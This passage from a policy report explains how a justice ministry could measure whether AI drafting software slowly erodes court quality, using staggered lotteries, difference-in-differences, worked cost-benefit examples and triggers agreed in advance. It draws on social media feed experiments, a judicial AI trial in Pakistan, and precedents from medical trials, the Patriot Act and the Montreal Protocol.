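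Cohen-Sasson, for example, studied the rise in American plaintiffs without lawyers using an *interrupted time series*, which compares the trend before and after a date. The share of such plaintiffs grew by less than 0.1 percentage points a year before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and by about three points a year afterwards. The share did not jump significantly at the release itself, which would fit people adopting ChatGPT gradually. Controlling for the pandemic barely changed the result.

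But anything else that changed after late 2022 could also have steepened the line, and Cohen-Sasson does not claim that AI caused the rise. The change also varied by type of case. The share rose by 7.4 points in civil rights cases, hardly moved in intellectual property and fell by 3.7 points in immigration. A shock that affected all lawsuits equally could not produce this pattern, but rising household debt might, because it affects some kinds of dispute more than others.

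Weak institutions may also adopt AI sooner. Suppose courts with growing backlogs are the first to buy drafting software, and their judges were already answering fewer arguments each year. Anyone who compared courts with and without AI in 2032 would blame the software for a decline that began before the courts bought it. Conversely, if well-funded courts adopt first and would have improved anyway, their improvement could hide harm from the software.

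### Comparing courts that adopt with courts that wait

A *difference-in-differences* study compares the change in courts that adopt AI with the change in courts that do not. Suppose the index falls from 0.85 to 0.81 in the adopting courts and from 0.83 to 0.82 in the others. The estimated effect is

(0.81 − 0.85) − (0.82 − 0.83) = −0.03

The two groups can start at different levels, and a shock that hits both equally cancels out.

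*How Divorce Reforms Induced Married Couples to Supply More Labor* (2026), an economics paper that uses this method, briefly sets out the assumptions behind it. *Parallel trends* means that, without AI, court i's expected index in year t would be αᵢ + βₜ, where αᵢ is the court's own level and βₜ is a yearly change common to all courts. *No anticipation* means that courts do not change before they adopt AI. A court that stopped training clerks in 2027 because it expected software in 2028 would violate this assumption. The simple comparison also requires that one court's adoption does not affect other courts.

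If these assumptions hold, many courts together can reveal a decline much sooner than one. Suppose 100 courts adopt AI and 100 do not. Both groups would otherwise follow the same trend, AI lowers the index by an additional 0.005 a year in the adopting courts, and each court has independent noise of 0.03. With one baseline year, the standard error of the difference in differences is

√(4 × 0.03² / 100) = 0.006

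because the estimate combines four group averages. The gap has to reach 2.8 times that, or about 0.017, so it becomes detectable in about the fourth year after the baseline.

This calculation is optimistic if courts tend to have bad years at the same time. Suppose all the adopting courts are in one region and all the others in another, and each region has additional noise of 0.01 a year that affects all its courts. The gap would then not be detectable until about the twelfth year. Adding more courts in the same two regions would hardly help.

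With a single baseline year, the ministry also cannot check whether the trends were parallel before adoption, and even three years allow only a weak check. If the adopting courts were already declining faster than the others by 0.005 a year, three baseline readings would reveal this less than 40% of the time, while five would reveal it about 96% of the time. If the ministry missed the earlier decline, it would mistake it for an effect of AI.

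Courts rarely all adopt AI in the same year, and this *staggered adoption* lets the courts still waiting serve as a comparison for those that have started. The traditional regression, two-way fixed effects, estimates one average effect after allowing for each court's usual level and for changes common to all courts each year. It also uses courts that already have AI as a comparison for later adopters. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025), a study of how the AI coding tool Cursor affects open-source software projects, warns that this regression can give biased results if the effect changes over time.

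Suppose AI does more damage each year, lowering a court's index by 0.01 in the first year of use, another 0.02 in the second and another 0.03 in the third, while nothing else changes.

| | Total effect of AI by 2029 | Total effect by 2030 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courts with AI since 2028 | −0.03 | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| Courts with AI since 2030 | 0 | −0.01 | −0.01 |

If a researcher used the early courts as the comparison for the late ones, the estimated effect in 2030 would be −0.01 − (−0.03) = +0.02. AI would seem to improve the late courts, although it harms every court that uses it. This error matters when harm builds up slowly.

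The divorce and coding papers use a newer method that avoids the problem. It estimates each court's usual level and each year's common change using only courts that do not yet have AI. It then predicts what each adopting court would have scored without AI and subtracts this from the actual score. The method stops working when the last court adopts AI, because no court is left to show the next year's common change.

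### When the comparison group changes too

AI can affect even courts that haven't adopted it. Their judges may copy passages from AI-drafted judgments elsewhere, or use a chatbot on their own phones. Suppose such *spillovers* lower the index by 0.003 a year in the 100 non-adopting courts, while it falls by 0.005 in the adopting ones. The gap then grows by only 0.002 a year and becomes detectable in about the ninth year instead of the fourth. Even then, the ministry will underestimate the damage from AI by more than half.

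Spillovers can also exaggerate an effect. If people with simple claims choose the adopting courts because they are faster, the other courts keep the hard cases. Their written reasons may get worse because of that alone, which would make the adopting courts look better than they are.

As AI spreads, the courts that still don't use it become less typical. If only five of 200 courts have no AI in 2034, they may be the smallest, the poorest or those with the most sceptical judges. Five courts are also too few to average out random variation.

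The comparison also removes any effect of AI that reaches all courts equally. If lawyers everywhere use AI to write longer submissions, judges everywhere may answer a smaller share of the arguments. Difference-in-differences subtracts this decline as a common shock. A study could therefore correctly find that a court's own software does no harm and still miss the harm that AI use outside the courts does to every court in the country.

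### The 2020 election experiments

Researchers have had similar trouble measuring social media's effect on politics, even with large randomised experiments. In a study of the 2020 US election, academics worked with Meta to change the Facebook and Instagram feeds of randomly chosen users who had agreed to take part. They surveyed these users and a control group before and after the vote. The academics took no payment from Meta, registered their analysis plans in advance and had the final say over the text of their papers.

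Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, studied 23,377 Facebook users for three months. In the treatment group, they cut the share of content from politically like-minded sources from about 54% to 36%. This had no measurable effect on eight attitudes, including *affective polarisation* (how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other). The results were precise enough to rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more.

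Other changes to the feed also had little effect. Guess and colleagues, in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, replaced the algorithm's ranking with chronological order and found no significant change in polarisation over three months. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, removed political adverts for six weeks before the election and found no detectable effect on polarisation, political knowledge or turnout.

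In the project's latest paper, *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026) showed users about 70% less content from pages, groups and accounts that repeatedly post falsehoods. They found no measurable effect on beliefs or attitudes, even among people who had previously seen a lot of this content.

The 70% cut removed only about three of the 250 posts a typical Facebook participant saw each day, as misinformation researcher Marian-Andrei Rizoiu points out in UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026). He adds that the study counted a source as untrustworthy only after Meta's fact-checking partners had caught it at least twice, so falsehoods they missed stayed in both groups' feeds.

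The main dispute is about what the control group saw. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Meta introduced 63 emergency changes to the feed around the election, partway through the experiments. In their data, the share of news views that went to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% during that period. Guess and colleagues had found less untrustworthy content in the algorithm's feed than in the time-ordered one, and the emergency changes may explain much of that difference.

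According to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*, the original team replied that its results applied to the algorithm in use at the time and that its main conclusions stood. Meta said it had been open about the measures, but the project's independent observer recalled little discussion of them among the researchers. The argument has since widened to include Meta's influence over such research. In *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*, González-Bailón and Lazer (2025) deny giving Meta control over how they coded variables. Their critics argue in *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* that relying on a platform's own classifiers makes findings hard to replicate.

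Bagchi and colleagues are right about what the experiments can show. Random assignment still made the comparison between the groups fair, so the null results hold for the autumn of 2020. But the control group was using an unusually clean version of Facebook, so comparing alternatives with it could have missed any harm from the ordinary algorithm.

### Newer experiments on feeds

Later researchers found ways to work without the platforms' cooperation, and some did find effects. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024, published in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to rearrange the feeds of 1,256 users of X for a week. For some users, the extension moved posts that expressed hostility to the other party or to democratic norms further down the feed, and for others it added more of them. On a scale from 0 to 100, people who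 saw fewer such posts felt about two degrees warmer towards the other party than the control group, and people who saw more felt about two and a half degrees colder.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 users of Facebook, X and Reddit for six months around the 2024 election. Together, the rankings reduced an index of polarisation by 0.03 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by 1.5 degrees, about as much as it grows in the United States over two and a half years on average. The rankings had no significant effect on support for political violence or on knowledge of the news.

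That effect is small, and because the study had ten main outcomes, one could look significant by chance. The result is more convincing because Piccardi and colleagues found a change in the same direction with a similar method.

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) offer a reason why earlier experiments found so little. In 2023 they paid 4,965 X users to use either the algorithm's feed or a time-ordered one for about seven weeks. People who switched from the time-ordered feed to the algorithm became more conservative on current issues, by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined index. People who switched the other way did not move back. The algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, and users kept following those activists after the algorithm was turned off.

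So an experiment that switches an algorithm off can show no effect even if switching it on had one. This matters for the Facebook results, because those participants had already used the algorithm for years. But Gauthier and colleagues did not randomly assign the feeds people used before the experiment. Only 24% had been using the time-ordered feed, and people who avoid the default setting may react differently from everyone else. Neither switch changed affective polarisation or party loyalty. University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests these may take much longer to shift than an experiment of several weeks.

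### Why three months cannot settle ten years

Suppose a feed makes people more polarised by 0.01 standard deviations every three months. A three-month experiment as precise as the one by Nyhan and colleagues would almost certainly miss this, because it could not reliably detect effects smaller than 0.019 standard deviations. If the effect continued to accumulate at that rate, it would reach 0.4 standard deviations after ten years. Nyhan and colleagues say that their design cannot capture cumulative effects over years.

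A short experiment can also overstate a lasting effect. In the study by Piccardi and colleagues, people felt less angry and sad while using a feed with fewer hostile posts, and angrier and sadder while using one with more, but neither difference was significant in the survey afterwards. Multiplying a one-week result by 520 is therefore not a sound way to estimate the effect over ten years, just as a null result is not proof of safety.

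Changing a few thousand people's feeds also leaves the rest of society as it was. If every user had a feed that rewarded calm posts, politicians and journalists might write differently, and users would see the results in one another's posts. Stray and colleagues say their experiment cannot estimate such effects, but they expect the effects would make the improvement larger. In other settings, the wider effects could be harmful.

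The same limits apply to a three-month trial of drafting software in a court. Experienced judges would still have the skills they learned without the software. Judges who join later and never practise drafting without it might lack those skills, but the trial would not include these judges.

### Experiments with AI in courts

In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) report the first large field experiment with generative AI in a national justice system. They built JudgeGPT, an assistant for Pakistan's trial courts based on the country's laws and rulings. They randomly divided 1,559 judges in 118 courts into three groups. One group received the assistant and training in how to use it. Another received the assistant and a general course on technology and law, and the control group received only the course.

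Judges with the specific training used the assistant about four times as much as judges who had access to it but took only the general course. They used it more for limited tasks, such as summarising and improving text, and less for open legal questions, where its answers are harder to check. Districts with more of these judges resolved more cases. At the median level of exposure, the increase was 1,848 cases per district a year, or 6.3%. Appeals fell slightly, and measured writing quality rose slightly.

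This is strong evidence that AI can help a court do more work. Random assignment deals with reverse causation, and only about a quarter of the judges knew tools like ChatGPT beforehand, so the control group was unusually free of AI. Counting cases by district also captures any help that judges with the assistant gave to colleagues without it. But Pakistan may gain more than other countries because it has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union.

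The evidence on quality is weaker. Fewer appeals can mean better decisions or discouraged litigants, and the writing scores come partly from a language model, though one that experts validated. None of the outcomes measures how well judges decide cases without the assistant, so the result fits both a lasting improvement and a slow loss of expertise in which output rises at first.

Other court trials have been smaller and also measure mostly short-term effects. *AI and Judicial Productivity* describes a pilot in the Brazilian city of Fortaleza that tested whether clerks get through more work each day when software groups similar rulings for them. The Superior Court of Québec's *AI Pilot Project Report* (2026) describes a trial with 22 volunteer judges, about 11% of the court, in three staggered groups. The staggering helps, but volunteers may be keener on AI than their colleagues, and four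 months is too short to show a change in skill.

Software projects show more clearly why the length of a study matters. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* found that Cursor increased the speed of work in the short term and the complexity of the code in the long term. A study that measured only early speed would have reported a success. Open-source projects differ from courts, but they keep dated records of every change, which makes delayed harm much easier to find.

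### What to arrange before the rollout

A ministry that cannot install software in 200 courts at once can draw lots to decide which courts go first. A lottery prevents struggling courts from adopting sooner than others, and it adds little burden if some courts have to wait anyway. Courts that share judges, lawyers or a building should adopt together, because otherwise the software will also affect the courts that are still waiting.

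Some courts then have to wait several years, and if AI shortens cases by months, they go without that benefit while they wait. The table shows how the size of the waiting group and the number of baseline years affect the result, with the same decline of 0.005 a year and independent noise of 0.03 as before.

| Courts that start | Courts that wait | Baseline years | Gap detectable in about |
|---|---|---|---|
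| 100 | 100 | 1 | Year 4 |
| 160 | 40 | 1 | Year 5 |
| 100 | 100 | 5 | Year 3 |
| 160 | 40 | 5 | Year 4 |

With five years of baseline data, the ministry could give the software to 160 courts immediately and learn the answer as soon as it would by starting with 100 courts and one year of baseline data. If it then introduced the software to the remaining 40 courts over several years, it would keep a comparison group for longer, though the group would shrink.

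Reading 200 judgments from each of 200 courts would take lawyers about 80,000 hours for every year covered, but the ministry can postpone most of this reading until the planned test. It could also have a language model mark the judgments, with lawyers checking a sample. The lawyers should check AI-drafted and human-written judgments separately, because a model might give higher marks to text that resembles its own.

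The register of AI tools described earlier should also show which judges in each court use the software and how often. Otherwise, a court that bought the software and ignored it would count as an adopter, and its unchanged results would make any effect look smaller. The ministry should also ask judges in the waiting courts about their own use of chatbots. Anonymous surveys are probably best, since judges are unlikely to admit unauthorised use under their own names.

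Before the first court starts, the ministry should publish a test plan that names the main indicator, the smallest decline worth detecting, the year of the test, the courts in each group and the statistical method. Otherwise officials could check six indicators every year for five years and report whichever result suited them.

In 2020, Meta could change Facebook's feed during the experiments without registering the change, so publishing a plan would not have been enough. The ministry's contract should therefore require the vendor to announce each new version of the drafting software and keep a dated list of changes. If the vendor replaces the model in the third year, researchers can examine the years before and after separately.

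## Deciding when to act on weak evidence

Even a ministry that introduces drafting software by lottery in 200 courts would wait three to five years for a reliable result, and one that watched a single court could wait 15. Meanwhile, it has to keep deciding whether more courts should get the software. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this an "evidence dilemma" because policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

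### Collingridge's dilemma

In 1980, David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a dilemma in controlling technology. Early on, people can still control a technology but know too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

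In the first year, when ten courts use the drafting software, the ministry can switch it off in an afternoon, but nobody knows whether judges will lose their skills. By the tenth year, 200 courts depend on it and the clerks who used to draft judgments have retired. Tests with planted mistakes may now show that judges have stopped checking its drafts, but the courts could not keep up with their cases without the software.

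*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out that Collingridge thought the dilemma could be overcome. Since he distrusted forecasts, he looked for ways to make mistakes easy to correct. He recommended keeping several options open, moving in small steps and preferring technologies with a low "control cost", meaning the cost of correcting a wrong decision. The ministry could follow this advice by using two vendors, signing one-year contracts and storing judgments in a format that any program can read. It would pay more per court because it would lose the discount for a single large order.

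He also described a trap he called the "hedging circle". Energy planners expected demand to grow, so they built more power stations. Consumers then used the extra power, which seemed to confirm the forecast. Courts could fall into the same trap if faster judgments attract so many more lawsuits that the courts can handle them only with the software.

Genus and Stirling object that Collingridge never explains how to identify the people a technology will affect, or how those people could influence decisions when others have more power. In the courts, the losing parties are the first to see a badly reasoned judgment, but they have no say in what software the ministry buys.

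### Cost-benefit reasoning and precaution

In cost-benefit analysis, officials estimate how likely and how valuable each outcome is and choose the option with the best expected result. The precautionary principle concerns what to do when those estimates are poor. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Environmentalists went further in the 1998 Wingspread Declaration, which puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes a potentially harmful activity.

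Cost-benefit analysis is least reliable when the available evidence is a biased sample of the effects. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that evidence about AI is biased in this way because researchers study what is easy to measure, companies choose what to disclose, and much of the research comes from firms that regulation would affect. If courts used AI, the hours saved would show up within a month but any loss of skill would take years to appear, so an early analysis would tend to include the benefits and miss the harm.

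Casper and colleagues add that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. This history justifies suspicion, but it does not show that any particular call for evidence is insincere. In one of the articles they criticise, Bommasani and others ask for strong evidence only before "highly committal" policies, and they support incident reporting and monitoring. Casper and colleagues' own proposals would mostly gather evidence. The two sides disagree about how much proof a burdensome restriction needs, but neither gives the ministry a reason to delay measuring.

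The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002) makes the main objection to precaution in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*. He argues that a strong version of the principle gives no guidance, because every option carries some risk, including doing nothing. If the ministry pauses the software, people may again wait 14 months for a judgment instead of five, and some could lose their homes in that time. A rule against any step that might cause serious harm would forbid both pausing the software and using it. He thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice the risks of a new technology more than those of the status quo.

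In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, Steel describes a dilemma raised by critics, who argue that weak versions of the principle are trivial and strong ones are incoherent. He considers proportionality, or matching the precaution to the size of the risk, the key to an answer, but finds that its supporters have left it too vague. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner offers a narrower rule, recommending precaution when nobody knows the probabilities, the precaution is certain to prevent a catastrophe, it costs very little, and any alternative might end in catastrophe. A pause in the courts' use of AI would fail at least two of these conditions, since it is expensive and might not bring lost skills back.

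The weak version of the principle is less trivial than its critics claim, because some people do hold the position it rejects. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". The principle is useful to the ministry because it allows the ministry to act before it has proof. The ministry still has to decide how probable the harm must be before it acts, and cost-benefit analysis helps with that decision.

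### A worked decision

Suppose a pause causes a loss of 10 units but would prevent a loss of 100 if the software is eroding the courts. If *p* is the probability of erosion, the pause prevents an expected loss of 100*p*. The pause is worthwhile when 100*p* is more than 10, which means *p* is above 10%.

The ministry starts at 5%, so it should not pause yet. It then runs a yearly check that raises an alarm in 60% of cases where erosion is real and in 20% of cases where it is not. Out of 1,000 ministries in the same position, the results would be:

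| | Erosion is real | No erosion | Share with real erosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 30 | 190 | 30 of 220, or 13.6% |
| Silence | 20 | 760 | 20 of 780, or 2.6% |
| All | 50 | 950 | 5% |

The ministry should pause after an alarm, even though about six in seven alarms are false, and carry on when there is no alarm.

The expected cost is 5 if the ministry never pauses, 10 if it always pauses and 4.2 if it pauses only after an alarm. The check is therefore worth at most 0.8. A better check that caught 80% of real erosion with a 10% false-alarm rate would be worth about 2.7.

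The starting figure of 5% is a judgement, and officials may disagree about it. But anyone who starts between about 4% and 18% should make the same decision after this check: pause if there is an alarm and carry on if there is none. Outside that range, the check cannot change the decision, so it is not worth running.

Different costs change the answer more:

| Change to the example | Pause pays above | After silence (2.6%) | Before the check (5%) | After an alarm (13.6%) |
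|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | Carry on | Carry on | Pause |
| Pause costs only 2 | 2% | Pause | Pause | Pause |
| Pause costs 20 | 20% | Carry on | Carry on | Carry on |
| Pause prevents only half the loss | 20% | Carry on | Carry on | Carry on |
| Pause also gives up AI benefits worth 15 | 25% | Carry on | Carry on | Carry on |
| Nobody can repair the damage, so the loss is 300 | 3.3% | Carry on | Pause | Pause |

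If AI's benefits are large, the ministry needs stronger evidence but not certainty. A second, independent alarm of the same quality would raise the probability from 13.6% to 32%, which is enough to justify a pause even in the fifth row. The second alarm would add much less if both alarms relied on the same lawyers reading the same judgments.

### Losses that nobody can undo

Treating an irreversible loss as just a larger loss leaves out the value of being able to change course. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) explains this with an example from the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, in which officials must decide whether to let loggers clear an ancient redwood forest. If officials keep the forest, they can still allow logging later, but they can't undo the clearing. Keeping the forest therefore has an additional *option value* when they expect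 to learn more about the costs and benefits.

The same reasoning applies to the courts. Suppose a decisive test in two years will show whether erosion is real, and a remedy will then cost 10 if it is. A short pause until the test costs 3. If the ministry carries on instead, two years of real erosion do damage worth 20 where the courts can recover, and the full 100 where they cannot. With a 5% probability of erosion, the expected costs are:

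| | Carry on until the test | Pause until the test |
|---|---|---|
| The courts can recover | 0.05 × (20 + 10) = 1.5 | 3 + 0.05 × 10 = 3.5 |
| The courts cannot recover | 0.05 × 100 = 5 | 3 + 0.05 × 10 = 3.5 |

It is better to carry on if the damage can be repaired and to pause if it can't, even when the probability of erosion is the same in both cases.

This argument depends on learning something during the pause. If nobody runs the test, the ministry loses 3 and learns nothing. Pausing the software in every court could prevent the test, because no judges would be using it. The ministry would do better to keep the software in some courts, chosen by lottery, and pause it in the rest.

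Sunstein also points out that both sides may face irreversible losses. A claimant who waits nine more months for a disability payment never gets those months back. Sunstein also describes a second kind of irreversibility, the loss of something unique that money does not measure well, such as a species. A tradition of judges reasoning through cases might be another example. Officials can still assign that tradition a value of 100, but they should say openly that this is a political choice.

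### Can a warning come before a collapse?

The example so far assumes that damage builds up steadily, but some systems change little for years and then collapse. A lake can absorb fertiliser from nearby farms for a long time before its water turns cloudy, and it may stay cloudy even after the farmers use less.

In theory, such a system slows down before it tips. *Detecting the Collapse of Cooperation in Evolving Networks* describes three signs of this *critical slowing down*. The system takes longer to recover from disturbances, its fluctuations grow, and each measurement becomes more like the one before (rising autocorrelation). A simple model shows why the three go together:

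x(t+1) = a · x(t) + noise

Here x might be how far a court's backlog is from its normal level, and *a* is the share of a disturbance that remains a week later. The variance of x is the variance of the noise divided by 1 − a². If *a* is 0.5, half of a disturbance disappears within a week. If *a* rises to 0.9, half of it takes almost seven weeks to disappear, and the variance of x is about four times as large. If *a* reaches 1, the backlog no longer returns to normal.

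Ecologists have seen these signs in real lakes. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* describes a Wisconsin experiment in which researchers gradually increased the pressure from predatory fish until the lake's food web changed. Variance and autocorrelation rose before the change. In another lake, sediment showed that conditions had flickered between clear and cloudy for years before the lasting change.

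The evidence from ordinary monitoring data is less convincing. For the Baltic Sea, *Early Detection of Ecosystem Regime Shifts* found clear warnings in some indicators and weak or no warnings in others. Which indicators worked is clear only in hindsight, so a manager at the time would not have known which to trust. O’Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023) concluded, as their title states, that *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*. Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013), in *Early warning signals*, explain that some sudden shifts happen without the system slowing down first, and that slowing down is not always followed by a sudden shift.

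There is reason to think societies can tip too. *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies* argues that past investments, the pull of majority opinion and elites with an interest in the existing order hold a society in place until distrust spreads from person to person. The study reports that Pueblo societies in the American Southwest lost resilience before they changed radically. But a few transformations in one region cannot show how often societies lose resilience without then transforming.

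People also respond to trouble more deliberately than fish do. *Network resilience* (2020) reports that in models combining human behaviour with an ecosystem, people's responses can partly weaken the warning signs, and the same sign can precede either collapse or preservation. If the ministry sends extra judges whenever a court backlog grows, the backlog will look stable until there are no more judges to send. More encouragingly, *Modelling coupled human–environment complexity for the future of the biosphere* reports that in many such models, social data predicted a shift better than environmental data did.

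A court would need frequent measurements to use the method. With ten yearly readings, an autocorrelation of 0.5 has a margin of error of roughly 0.5 either way, so the ministry can learn almost nothing from it. Three years of weekly backlog figures reduce the margin to about 0.14. The planned week without software, which the ministry could use as an indicator, is a more direct test because the disturbance is the same each time and the ministry can measure how long recovery takes.

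Even then, slowing down should count as weak evidence. Suppose it occurs before half of collapses and in 40% of courts that never collapse. Seeing it would raise the probability of collapse from 5% to only 6.2%, and not seeing it would lower the probability to 4.2%. Such a small increase might justify a closer look at the court but not a pause. A ministry that relied on this method alone could still be surprised by a collapse.

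### Responses short of withdrawal

The ministry has options other than pausing or carrying on. The costs and effects below are invented and use the same units, and the possible loss is set at 100. Each threshold is based on comparing the response with doing nothing.

| Response | Cost | Share of loss prevented | Worth its cost above | How easy it is to undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More measurement | 0.5 | None directly | Depends on whether it could change a decision | Immediately |
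| Random human review: judges decide some cases before they see a draft | 1 | 20% | 5% | Immediately |
| Preserved capacity: new judges train without the software, and all judges do some cases unaided | 2 | 50% | 4% | Within weeks |
| Sunset clause: permission to use the software expires unless parliament renews it | 1 | None directly | Depends on what parliament knows at renewal | By a vote |
| No further rollout | 3 | 40% | 7.5% | Within months |
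| Pause in all courts | 10 | 100% | 10% | Within months, but backlogs remain |
| Withdrawal | 40 | 100% | 40% | Over years, with a new contract and new training |

These figures change the earlier answer. After an alarm, when the probability of harm is 13.6%, a pause costs 10 and prevents an expected loss of 13.6, a gain of 3.6. Preserving capacity costs 2 and prevents an expected loss of 6.8, a gain of 4.8. If the ministry can choose only one, the pause is better only above 16%. Preserving capacity also makes sense before any alarm, since its threshold is below 5%, and it reduces the cost of a later withdrawal because some judges can still work without the software.

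More measurement is the easiest response to justify, which also makes it the easiest way to avoid acting. If officials answer every alarm by commissioning another study, the measurements have no value because they never change a decision. Withdrawing the system makes sense mainly when institutional erosion is likely and would resume after a pause.

A restriction can also have lasting effects. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) warns that an early intervention can set a system on a course that is hard to correct with later rules. For example, if the ministry allowed only one approved vendor as a precaution, it could end up dependent on that vendor. The paper recommends treating AI policies as provisional and building in ways to revise and reverse them from the start.

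### Triggers agreed in advance

By the time a warning appears, the officials who bought the software have reputations to protect and the vendor has a contract to defend. They can always find a reason why this year's figures are unusual. If the ministry has already written down how it will respond to each result, these arguments have to take place before anyone knows whom the result will embarrass.

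A trigger needs a number, a deadline and a response. Suppose judges caught 75 of 100 planted mistakes before the software arrived. The rule could be that if they catch fewer than 65 of 100 in any year, no new court gets the software and every judge decides one case in five unaided, starting within three months. If judges still catch 75% on average, chance alone would set off this trigger in about one year in 100. If they have slipped to 60%, it would go off in about four years in five. The rule should also state when the restrictions end, for example after two years above 70, because otherwise a false alarm could leave them in place forever.

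The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes two ways to design such rules for AI developers. Some frameworks require protective measures when new evidence of risk appears, while others require evidence of safety before a release. The choice matters most when tests are weak. If auditors plant only ten mistakes a year, they will rarely prove either a decline or its absence, so the software would spread under the first design and stop under the second. The ministry could use the first design for courts that already have the software and the second for courts that do not yet have it.

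AI developers mostly apply their triggers themselves. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but Bengio and colleagues report that most such measures remain voluntary. The ministry has a similar conflict of interest because it chose the software. A market surveillance authority can order corrections under Article 79, but only after it suspects a risk in a particular system.

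A national audit office would be a better judge of whether the result has crossed the threshold, because it usually reports to parliament and already has access to public bodies' records. But it should not tell judges how to work, so a judicial council (a body that runs the courts independently of the government) could impose the response. The council might be reluctant to restrict software that its members like, so it should have to act by the deadline or publish its reasons for not acting.

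### How such rules have worked elsewhere

Medical trials are the closest model for an independent trigger. In the Women's Health Initiative, an American trial of hormone therapy with 16,608 women, a separate monitoring board reviewed the results against limits set in advance. In 2002, after an average of 5.2 years instead of the planned 8.5, breast cancer cases crossed the limit. The board recommended stopping the trial, and it stopped within weeks. The trigger worked as planned, although doctors argued for years about how far the result applied to younger women.

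Staged approval has a weaker record when the product is already on sale. The US Food and Drug Administration approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, in 2011 on condition that its maker run another trial. In 2019 the trial found no benefit, but the drug stayed on the market until 2023 because the maker contested its withdrawal. A court contract could avoid this delay by allowing continued use only if the product passes a test, so the vendor would gain nothing by stalling.

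A sunset clause forces legislators to decide whether to renew a law, but it does not give them the facts they need to decide. In 2001 the US Congress gave 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act an expiry date at the end of 2005, and in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. Congress renewed another, on business records, several times while the government was secretly using it to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. The public learned of the bulk collection only from a leak in 2013, and Congress ended it two years later.

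The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is a more successful example. Governments first agreed to halve their use of the main chemicals while scientists were still establishing what caused the hole over Antarctica. The treaty required regular reviews based on expert assessments. After these reviews, governments agreed to phase the chemicals out completely by 2000, and then brought the date for rich countries forward to 1996. It helped that manufacturers could develop substitutes, and that scientists could measure the ozone layer far more precisely than anyone can yet measure how well a court works.

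The AI Act also has review clauses, but the first review came before the high-risk rules had produced any monitoring data. The ministry can avoid this problem by setting its sunset clause to take effect after its test results are due. If the comparison between courts is expected to produce results in the fifth year, permission to use the software could expire in the sixth.
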